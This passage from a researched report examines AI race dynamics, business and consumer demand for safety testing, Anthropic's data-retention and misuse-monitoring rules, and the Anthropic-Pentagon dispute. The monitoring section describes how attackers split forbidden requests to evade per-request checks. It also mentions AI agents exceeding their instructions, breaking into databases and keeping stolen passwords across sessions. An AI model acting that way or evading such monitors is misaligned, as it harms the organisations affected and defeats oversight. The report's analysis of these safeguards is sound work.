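| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest and the shared hazard multiply each other's effects, so the share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which is addressed first. If the contest disappears and the shared hazard remains, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the level under the common rule. If each lab first has to count the full hazard that its research creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement.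 Gan reports an average of 65 percent for the contest, which is a reasonable convention rather than a measure of its separate effect.

Under the common rule, capability research gets 0.06 percent of computing power and nearly stops. The labs finish only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by no more than a year, they would take 30 months and face a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

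In the model, the labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan regards this as an idealized case. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign competitors can read what they do publish.

### If only one lab slows down

A voluntary agreement on the slow pace would not last in this model, because each lab would gain by breaking it. If one lab keeps to it anyway, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of the one the common rule achieves.

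When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always slow down too. For small changes among similar labs, Gan finds that they do so only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. One lab's slowdown improves the others' odds of winning. If the prize is nearly all that matters to them, they feel safer in their lead and slow down. If the prize is small compared with what they keep without winning, the better odds make extra effort more worthwhile, and they speed up.

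Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hopeful result about commitments therefore seems most likely to apply to a race between two companies or one in which the winner takes nearly everything.

### Audits that leave speed free

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026 that covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from being a month ahead.

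Audits could still reduce the danger. If they raised every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The labs would respond by putting the remaining 75 percent into capability research. With the same safety effort under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. With 25 percent more knowledge from each month of that research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent if labs kept the same speed. But racing labs would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, leaving the chance at 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain in safety.

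So even in a model where audits do not affect speed, they keep most of their benefit. A fall from 75 to 53.6 percent would be a very large gain if anything like it happened. However, Gan assumes the extra safety effort and does not study whether an audit would produce it. A lab whose existing safety research is enough to pass its audit would not change its effort or its speed.

### Which inputs matter

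All these figures describe an illustrative scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 18 months are therefore an input, and only the 69 months are calculated. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it is not evidence that they are doing so.

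Changes to the competition itself have large effects:

| Change to the scenario | Time to finish when racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A lead matters half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| A lead matters twice as much | 14.6 months | 81% |

These calculations assume a fixed total hazard, part of which an extra lab takes over. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may respond to newcomers by doing less research, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

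The results also depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25 percent at full speed, the common rule takes about 48 months by Gan's formula and lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest's average share of the improvement falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, the contest isn't needed to explain the race, because the labs' impatience and disregard for each other's losses are enough to make them go at least as fast as Gan assumes. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of disaster is 5 to 10 percent. Gan replies that his figure should be higher than such estimates because it applies to a world in which rapid progress has already begun. That is fair, but it doesn't establish how much higher his figure should be.

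Perhaps the most important assumption is that safety research produces new knowledge during the delay. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The benefit of waiting also shrinks if the danger passes quickly. When the full-speed race lasts less than about 13 months, using half the computing power is not a stable choice, however strong the contest. At Gan's original contest strength, the labs race as fast as they can.

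The payoffs leave out both the income labs earn from customers along the way and any loss to people outside the industry. The common rule therefore sets the best pace for the three labs, which may not be the best pace for everyone else.

### People in a small race

In the models, companies weigh every option correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a simple race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a technology company competing against one other company.

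In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen the unsafe option could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

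These maximums greatly change the expected payoff from playing unsafe. Over nine rounds against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who is always unsafe can expect about 109 units if the maximum risk is 10 percent, but only about 12 if it is 90 percent. Playing safe and sharing the prize brings 59. The players hardly reacted to the difference, choosing the unsafe option 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent in both other groups.

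The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and found almost no difference between them (a standardised effect, Cohen's d, of −0.03). The 10 percent group, which they added later, differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32, usually considered small to moderate effects. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict unsafe choices.

The opponent's previous choice was a much better predictor. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had made one. This is what one would expect if people cut corners because their rivals do, but the researchers warn that the link may not be causal, since each choice also reflects everything that happened earlier in the game.

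The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant without controlling for the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had been unsafe, trailing slightly lowered the estimated odds. In analyses that did not separate rounds by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe. None of this was in the study's original plan.

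Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk. Still, a ninefold increase in the maximum private risk lowered unsafe choices by only eight percentage points, which is weak evidence that liability may work less well in practice than in the models. A company with lawyers and several months to decide would presumably weigh the risk more carefully than someone playing for £2.

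### When customers can leave

The models by Choi and colleagues and by Gan both depend on how much of its lead a developer keeps after a rival arrives. Choi and colleagues describe several sources of first-mover advantage. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. A developer with a better model can use it to write code for the next one. Customers who have built a product into their work, or whose assistant has learned their habits, find it hard to leave. The rising cost of training leaves room for fewer companies, which favours those already established.

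Only some of these advantages weaken when customers can switch easily. Switching costs disappear by definition, and new user data goes to the supplier that customers switch to. Choi and colleagues cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that user data gives less of an advantage when rivals can obtain similar data or when more data soon stops helping. But a developer that uses its best model to build the next one keeps that advantage even if it has no customers. Easy switching therefore reduces the pressure to rush more in a race over office chatbots than in a race towards the systems in Gan's model.

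Where the advantage does come from customers, reducing it could have a large effect. In the two-firm example, the race becomes avoidable once the first firm keeps less than about 86 percent of the market, and it ends once that share falls below 75 percent. In Gan's scenario, halving the value of a lead lengthens the race from 18 months to more than 29. Neither model bases these quantities on real sales.

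Easy switching also hurts a developer that delays release for testing, because more customers will leave during the tests if they can move in an afternoon. The developer in the opening example loses the month's income whether or not those customers return. Easy switching removes the permanent loss, but waiting is profitable only if enough buyers also value the testing.

Choi and colleagues mention that the first firm may also keep a larger share because its product has been through a period of public use, while the newcomer's has only passed a test. Customers who care about safety might reasonably prefer the product with a track record. But the quickest way to build a track record is to release early and have nothing go wrong, so this demand for safety can reward the firm that tested less.

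## What business customers pay for

A company buying an AI product typically tries it, reviews its security, signs a contract and later decides whether to renew. A developer can profit from longer testing if the customer asks about safety at one of these stages and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### From trial to renewal

Business software used to sell slowly. A seller ran a pilot, made a business case and negotiated over security before the product went live. Amble and da Costa (2025), in *Need for Speed in AI Sales*, report that many buyers of AI now do their own research and consider only one or two products, and that a demonstration at the first meeting often replaces the pilot. Buyers also favour well-known names. A less famous product that its maker tested for longer may therefore lose the sale before anyone has asked about testing. (Seema Amble and James da Costa write for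 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, and drew on conversations with people who sell AI, so this is the seller's view.)

According to Amble and da Costa, buyers in the security review most often ask whether the seller trains models on their data, how it logs prompts and outputs, and what protects them from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model outputs as fact. Some buyers also red-team the product, attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. A bad answer to the review questions can end the sale, especially if the product will act inside the customer's core business. But these questions concern the buyer's own data and mistakes. A software company that builds on another firm's model could answer them equally well whether the model's developer had spent three days or twenty testing it for dangerous abilities.

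Contract terms can also prevent a sale. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the terms for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Automated systems scan the stored text for harmful content. A bank that has promised its clients that no outside supplier will hold their data can't accept those terms, however good the model is.

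Companies sometimes ask questions about a tool too late to affect the purchase. In *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI* (2026), the venture investor Mallun Yen describes companies struggling with a sprawl of AI tools that spread from the bottom up. If a security team first reviews a tool after several departments have come to depend on it, rejecting it would interrupt their work.

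Buyers can also have to revisit data terms they have already agreed with a supplier. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned companies that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its 30-day data retention rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic stored no customer data. Customers could keep the old terms only by staying with older models.

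By the time of renewal, a customer has used the product but may not have measured its results. About 70 percent of the people in Yen's survey don't measure AI's effect on their business. Those who do tend to look at results such as the share of support requests the software resolves, and these figures don't show accidents that testing prevented.

### What buyers say

The best statistical support for the view that buyers want speed is an a16z survey in which 70 percent called speed of deployment a top factor in dealing with AI vendors. Amble and da Costa don't report the number of buyers, the wording of the question, or how many buyers named security, price or quality. If buyers could choose several factors, the same 70 percent may have chosen security too.

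Speed of deployment is the time a customer needs to get a product working. It depends mostly on setup, staff training and connections to existing software, and has little to do with how long the developer tests. A developer could test a model for an extra month and still offer a product that customers can install in a day. In the survey, 57 percent of buyers expected a positive return within three months of purchase and another 11 percent expected one immediately, which suggests that they are impatient for results. However, a16z invests in technology companies and offers the article as advice on selling AI, so it has some interest in portraying buyers as eager.

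Yen's survey, run by her venture firm, Operator Collective, covers 123 chief executives, other senior executives and vice-presidents, with a median of 22 years' experience. A third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. The market the respondents describe is also very fragmented, since 69 percent of the tools they mentioned were each named by only one person.

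This makes the problem Akerlof described harder to solve. Even if developers disclosed everything they knew about their models, many customers would not have time to read it. A short verdict from someone they trust would help them more than another hundred pages of test results.

Yen's respondents asked for tools that connect to their existing systems, carry out tasks without constant prompting and know a particular field well. They did not ask for safety, but they worried about data leaks and had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. They may have left safety out because they considered it a requirement for any product.

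Neither article reports how buyers would choose between a safer product and a cheaper or more capable one. Both surveys record what buyers say they value. A manager can sincerely call security essential and then approve whatever level of it the preferred supplier offers. Purchases are better evidence of how much a buyer will give up for safety, although they rarely show why.

### What buyers do

Ramp, an American company that handles corporate card and invoice payments, publishes monthly figures on which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) puts the sample at more than 70,000 US businesses. According to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. The data therefore record actual purchases, but only by Ramp's customers, and they miss free use and AI bundled with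 other software.

Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* reports that 14.3 percent of the businesses paid Anthropic and 35.8 percent paid OpenAI in October 2025. A year later Anthropic was ahead. The table draws on Ramp's later monthly updates, through *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

| Month | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
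| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May (new method) | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | about 43.7% | about 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in April. In the next update, Ramp changed its method to capture more spending by large companies and reported that Anthropic had gained 2.5 percentage points in May while OpenAI had lost 0.1. Subtracting those changes from the May figures gives 38.5 percent for Anthropic and 39.6 percent for OpenAI in April. OpenAI therefore seems to have been slightly ahead in April under the new method, although Ramp describes Anthropic as "remaining" the leader in May. The trend matters more than the month of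 the crossover, and it is similar under both methods.

Most of Anthropic's early gains did not come from businesses that dropped OpenAI. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found in *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) that 79 percent of Anthropic's customers in January also paid OpenAI. Each developer was losing about 4 percent of its business customers a month, and OpenAI's rate should have been higher if many businesses had been leaving it for Anthropic.

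Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that by May, 52 percent of the businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Applied to the original April figures, this means that about 23 percent of all businesses paid both, 12 percent paid only Anthropic and 9 or 10 percent paid only OpenAI. The share paying only OpenAI had been about 20 percent in January and halved in three months, mostly because those businesses added Anthropic. Ramp also reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, but it doesn't define a switch, so some of them may have moved most of their work while keeping the old subscription.

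These percentages count a small subscription the same as a contract worth millions. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. These are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $16.32. A developer could therefore lose many cautious small customers with little effect on its revenue, but it would notice if a few of the largest began to insist on more testing.

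*Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp's customers spent 5.5 percent more on Anthropic in November than in October, and 6.2 percent less on OpenAI. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.2, early in November, which may explain part of the difference.

Investors publish differing estimates of Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of business spending on AI models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, puts Anthropic's share of what companies pay for direct access to models at 55 percent, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and OpenAI's at 31 percent. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic and benefits if others regard Anthropic as the market leader. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, which reports a survey of enterprises, found that 44 percent were using Anthropic's models in production but that OpenAI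 still had about 56 percent of spending. Both sources report large gains for Anthropic, and their figures may not conflict, because they cover different companies, periods and kinds of spending.

### Coding, price and outages

The timing of Anthropic's rise makes it doubtful evidence that businesses pay for safety. The company has presented itself as safety-focused since its founding and already had that reputation in early 2025, when only one in 25 of Ramp's businesses paid it. Something else must have changed, though safety may then have helped to persuade some customers.

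The most likely cause is coding. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Menlo describes it as the first model that could carry out complex, multi-step tasks with little supervision. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, use by AI agents tripled the following week. Anthropic's share of Ramp's businesses roughly doubled between October and March. Engineering teams were the main customers. According to Kharazian, they accounted for 72 percent of the October 2026 AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. If safety mattered to these engineers, it was probably in the form of reliability.

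Price can't explain the rise. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian reports that in February Anthropic won about 70 percent of contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time, although OpenAI's coding product was cheaper and roughly as good. He suggests that Anthropic had become fashionable, partly because of its contrast with OpenAI during a dispute over military contracts. Safety may be part of that appeal, and so may a preference among programmers that benchmarks don't measure, but payment records can't distinguish between the two.

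Anthropic made its April gains during weeks of frequent outages and usage limits, which is evidence against the idea that buyers were choosing the most dependable service. Ramp Economics Lab's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), which Kharazian wrote with the investment firm Coatue, put Anthropic's March gain at 6.3 percentage points, the largest monthly gain it had recorded for the company. Customers seem to have valued Claude's capabilities enough to put up with interruptions.

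Most businesses that bought from Anthropic in the spring bought from OpenAI as well, which is also hard to reconcile with strong demand for safety. A company that considered one developer's models unacceptably dangerous would presumably stop paying for them. These businesses may have reserved one supplier for sensitive work, but Ramp's data don't show which models they used for which tasks. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, gained 2.2 percentage points in October to reach 6.3 percent of businesses. Kharazian attributes the gain to its coding product, a popular agent and its computing power.

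Price did seem to matter when Anthropic released Fable 5. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, the model made up only 6 percent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month and 11.4 percent of their spending. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25 percent of OpenAI's tokens at about half the price. Kharazian concluded that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay for better performance. But he doesn't discuss the 30-day storage rule that came with Fable 5, which some companies could not accept even though they could afford the model.

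Prices then fell across the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price per million tokens fell 41 percent from its March peak, and describes companies that had made cheaper models the default for their staff. But in Kharazian's December figures, models in the most expensive class account for about a quarter of a business's AI bill when it first starts spending and 64 percent by the twenty-first month. So experienced customers will pay for quality, but these figures don't show that the quality they are buying is safety.

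### Monitoring against confidentiality

The dispute over Fable 5's storage rule shows more directly how business customers can change a developer's safety practices. Some of them had been using Claude under zero data retention, which meant Anthropic kept no copy of their prompts or Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended this for Fable 5 and for Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved partners can use. From June 9, 2026, users of either model had to accept 30 days of storage.

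Anthropic's reason for storing the data was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, or divide a break-in into many small tasks that each look innocent. A system that checks every request and then deletes it can't connect them. Anthropic promised not to train on the stored data. Its employees could read a conversation only if the system flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and a tamper-proof log would record each time they did.

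This was not enough for some customers. Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* that Microsoft restricted its employees from using Fable 5 in their internal version of the coding tool GitHub Copilot. They could still use older Claude models with zero data retention. A rule meant to increase monitoring therefore left them on models that Anthropic monitored less, though these were also less capable and so less dangerous.

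The objection was partly practical. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports customers' explanation that adding a supplier that holds sensitive data means notifying every client and revising contracts. In regulated industries, strict rules also govern who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. Customers generally accepted that a person should check the alerts, but many wanted one of their own employees to do it.

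On September 1, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers. *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, published by The Stack, reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Under Anthropic's system, the customer stores its prompts and outputs in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. Software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. It alerts the customer if it finds a suspicious pattern, and the customer's own staff investigate.

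*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, and that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. The system can also detect an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, such as one that breaks into an internal database. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

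Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention. The system's public beta opened only in late November, so for up to twelve weeks these customers could use the models without the stored record that Anthropic considered necessary for catching the most sophisticated attacks. Anthropic continued to check individual requests and limited the arrangement mainly to customers' internal applications, where the risk of misuse is probably lower. Still, it chose to give these customers the models before it could offer monitoring they would accept.

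Even at its most effective, the new system protects some people better than others. A company has a strong reason to investigate an alert about a thief using its account or an agent damaging its systems. It has less reason to investigate if its own managers are responsible for the misuse, and no one at Anthropic will read the conversation. It is also unclear from Anthropic's announcement whether the software can connect the parts of an attack that runs through several companies' accounts. This matters because Anthropic had documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

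Critics concerned about confidentiality had the opposite complaint. Before the announcement, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that moving the logs to the customer's cloud would not be zero data retention, because a compulsory copy would still exist. That difference could matter to a law firm worried about a court order for its records.

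One customer told Anthropic that the design allowed it to use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. This is direct testimony that changing a safeguard can bring in sales, though Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and many came from companies that had helped with the design. But control of their data won over the reluctant customers. They accepted monitoring for misuse once it no longer conflicted with that control, and because Anthropic doesn't charge for the monitoring, nobody knows what they would have paid for it.

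### Banks, hospitals and other buyers

Banks had the most visible influence on the outcome. Anthropic worked with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Eight of the center's members helped define what a bank would need: who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can access, and when a person may look at the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, who said the banks helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them". A small business with the same worry would have had to accept the standard terms or use an older model.

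There is less evidence about hospitals. Anthropic includes healthcare among the industries it consulted. US health-privacy law requires a hospital to have a contract called a business associate agreement with a supplier before the supplier can handle its patients' records. Anthropic's customers with such agreements can use its most capable models only in certain configurations. Compliance is therefore a condition of the sale, but this doesn't show that a hospital would pay extra for a model that does more than comply.

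The 30-day rule gave most other buyers little to object to. It changed nothing for consumers or for companies using Claude's ordinary chat service, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Many businesses had evidently accepted that storage without a special agreement.

Regulated buyers' demands affect some companies outside their industries. The data company Snowflake and the payments company Stripe both welcomed the new safeguards because they had their own customers' information to protect. A software firm that wants to sell to a bank has to meet the bank's conditions, so it will look for a model that lets it do so. A relatively small number of strict buyers can therefore influence what developers offer to a larger market. So far, their demands have mostly concerned data custody and access control, in which buyers have a clear interest.

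### How to measure the value of safety

A researcher could use the storage rule to separate the effect of one safeguard from the effect of price. When Fable 5 appeared, all customers faced the same high price and outages, but only those with zero data retention had to change their terms, so the responses of the two groups could be compared. Suppose the share of each group's Claude spending that went to the newest model in its first month had been as follows.

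| | Previous leading model | Fable 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with zero data retention | 10% | 4% | −6 points |
| Other customers | 12% | 11% | −1 point |

In this invented case, price and everything else common to both groups would explain one point of the fall, and the storage rule would explain the other five. This assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed the same way, which might be wrong if banks were also more worried about cost. A researcher would want to check this against several earlier releases. Ramp records daily use by model for some of its customers but would need to know their retention terms, while Anthropic has both the usage data and the terms.

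To learn how much buyers will pay for testing, a developer would have to vary the evidence of testing while keeping the product the same. It could offer all prospective customers the same model at the same price, but send half of them an outside auditor's report on an extra month of testing and the other half its usual sales material. It could then raise the price for some customers in each half and see how many still signed. Separate versions of the report could cover reliability, data protection and harm to third parties, to show which of these buyers will pay for.

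If 20 percent of prospects normally buy and the description of the tests raises this to 22 percent, the study would need about 6,500 prospects in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A developer can find that many small businesses but not that many large banks or technology companies, and the largest 1 percent of customers provide most of the revenue. To study these customers, researchers would probably have to ask purchasing teams to choose between hypothetical contracts that differ in price, performance and testing. The teams would have to weigh testing against the other two, but they would not be spending real money.

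## How consumers and government buyers respond

Researchers can make real offers to individuals more easily than to a bank's purchasing team. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made such offers to 610 people they recruited online to find out how much participants valued a guarantee against data leaks.

### What people bid for a privacy label

Participants first chose between two baskets of products. The ordinary basket was worth 20 coins, and one that an AI system had tailored to them was worth 35, with 50 coins equal to a dollar. To get the tailored basket, they had to hand over personal data, which might leak to a seller who would charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 percent. In a comparison group, no data could leak, and a lottery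 with the same odds decided who paid the extra 30 coins.

Everyone then bid up to 30 coins for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round, except the comparison group, who bid to escape the lottery. A computer drew a price between 0 and 30, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at the drawn price. People do best by bidding exactly what the label is worth to them, since the bid affects whether they buy but not what they pay.

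The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone worried about leaks could take the ordinary basket and lose only 15. People who had refused the AI in the first round should therefore bid 15. Those who had used it should bid less, since they had accepted the risk. A user who cared only about money would bid 9, the expected loss from a 30 percent chance of losing 30 coins.

On average, people who had refused the AI bid 13.6 coins, and those who had used it bid 17.7 (about 35 cents), which is more than the label could save anyone. Bids were about as high in the comparison group, where no data could leak, so people seem to have been paying mainly to avoid losing money, although Erlei and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of strong demand for certainty about privacy. Both averages are also near the middle of the permitted range, where they would fall if people had guessed. Overbidding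 also cost little, since a user who bid 17.7 coins for a label worth 9 would lose between two and three cents on average.

Participants could revise their bids after learning the results of the first round. Those whose data had leaked raised their bids by about three or four coins, while those who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. A leak therefore seems to bother people beyond the money it costs them, at least once it has happened.

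Vagueness about the risk had a clearer effect on sales. When people knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the AI, the same as in the comparison group. When they knew only a range centered on 30 percent, 42 percent used the AI if it needed data about their preferences and 34 percent if it needed their age, gender and income, compared with 56 percent in the comparison group. A company might therefore win customers by publishing an exact figure, even an unflattering one, if it knows the figure and customers believe it.

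The label in this experiment reduced the chance of a leak to zero and was never wrong, which no real certificate could match. An auditor examines some of a company's systems for a limited time, and can at best conclude that a leak has become less likely. If a certificate cut the risk from 30 to 20 percent, it would save a user 3 coins on average, compared with 9 for the label. If the user also thought there was an even chance that the certificate meant nothing, it would be worth 1.5 coins. Such doubts would be reasonable, since Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between the privacy labels in Apple's App Store and companies' actual policies.

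The label also protected the person who was bidding, so the experiment doesn't show what people would pay to protect strangers.

Earlier studies of labels mostly measured attitudes. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, in "Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI" (2023), surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label raised their trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease concerns about data more readily than concerns about model performance.

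Wording alone seems to have much less effect. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then described driving systems using the same word. The choice of word did not significantly affect people's confidence in using the systems or whether they blamed the AI when something went wrong. "Trustworthy" made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, although the label contained no information about testing.

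Older results from real purchases were less encouraging. Erlei and colleagues summarise field experiments in which many shoppers would not pay even a modest premium for a more private option. None of these studies varied whether an outsider had tested an AI system for dangerous behaviour, so none measured how much buyers would pay for such a test.

### Anthropic's two limits

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gave the public a chance to respond to a developer's safety policy through what they paid for. Claude was already running on the US military's classified networks, where it helped with intelligence analysis and operational planning. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

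*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different reason for each limit. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where the law still permits it. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer to work together on making them more reliable.

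Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opposed both exceptions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog post on the later court ruling, he had directed the department in January to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, explains that this designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Anthropic also lost its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million.

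The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies that sell to the military. Hegseth suggested that they would have to stop doing business with Anthropic altogether. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that the law restricted only contractors' use of Claude on military contracts. Even under that reading, a contractor might find it simpler to use one developer's model for all its work and choose one that the Pentagon allowed.

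Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the same two prohibited uses and adds a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, whereas Anthropic's limits had applied regardless of the law.

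OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's because it would run the models only in the cloud, operate its own safety filters and keep its own security-cleared staff involved. These controls could prevent misuse that a contract only forbids, though their strength depends on what the filters can detect. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans to their agreement, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Four days earlier, Amodei had used almost exactly this example to explain why existing law was not enough. OpenAI said the new wording made its principles clearer. Many people had deleted ChatGPT over the preceding weekend, so public pressure probably played some part in the change.

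### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, a deadline that passed at the beginning of September. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 10 that 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a day later that the rest would soon follow. So even a customer that could order its staff to switch needed more than six months.

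Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. It won in San Francisco. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judge also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

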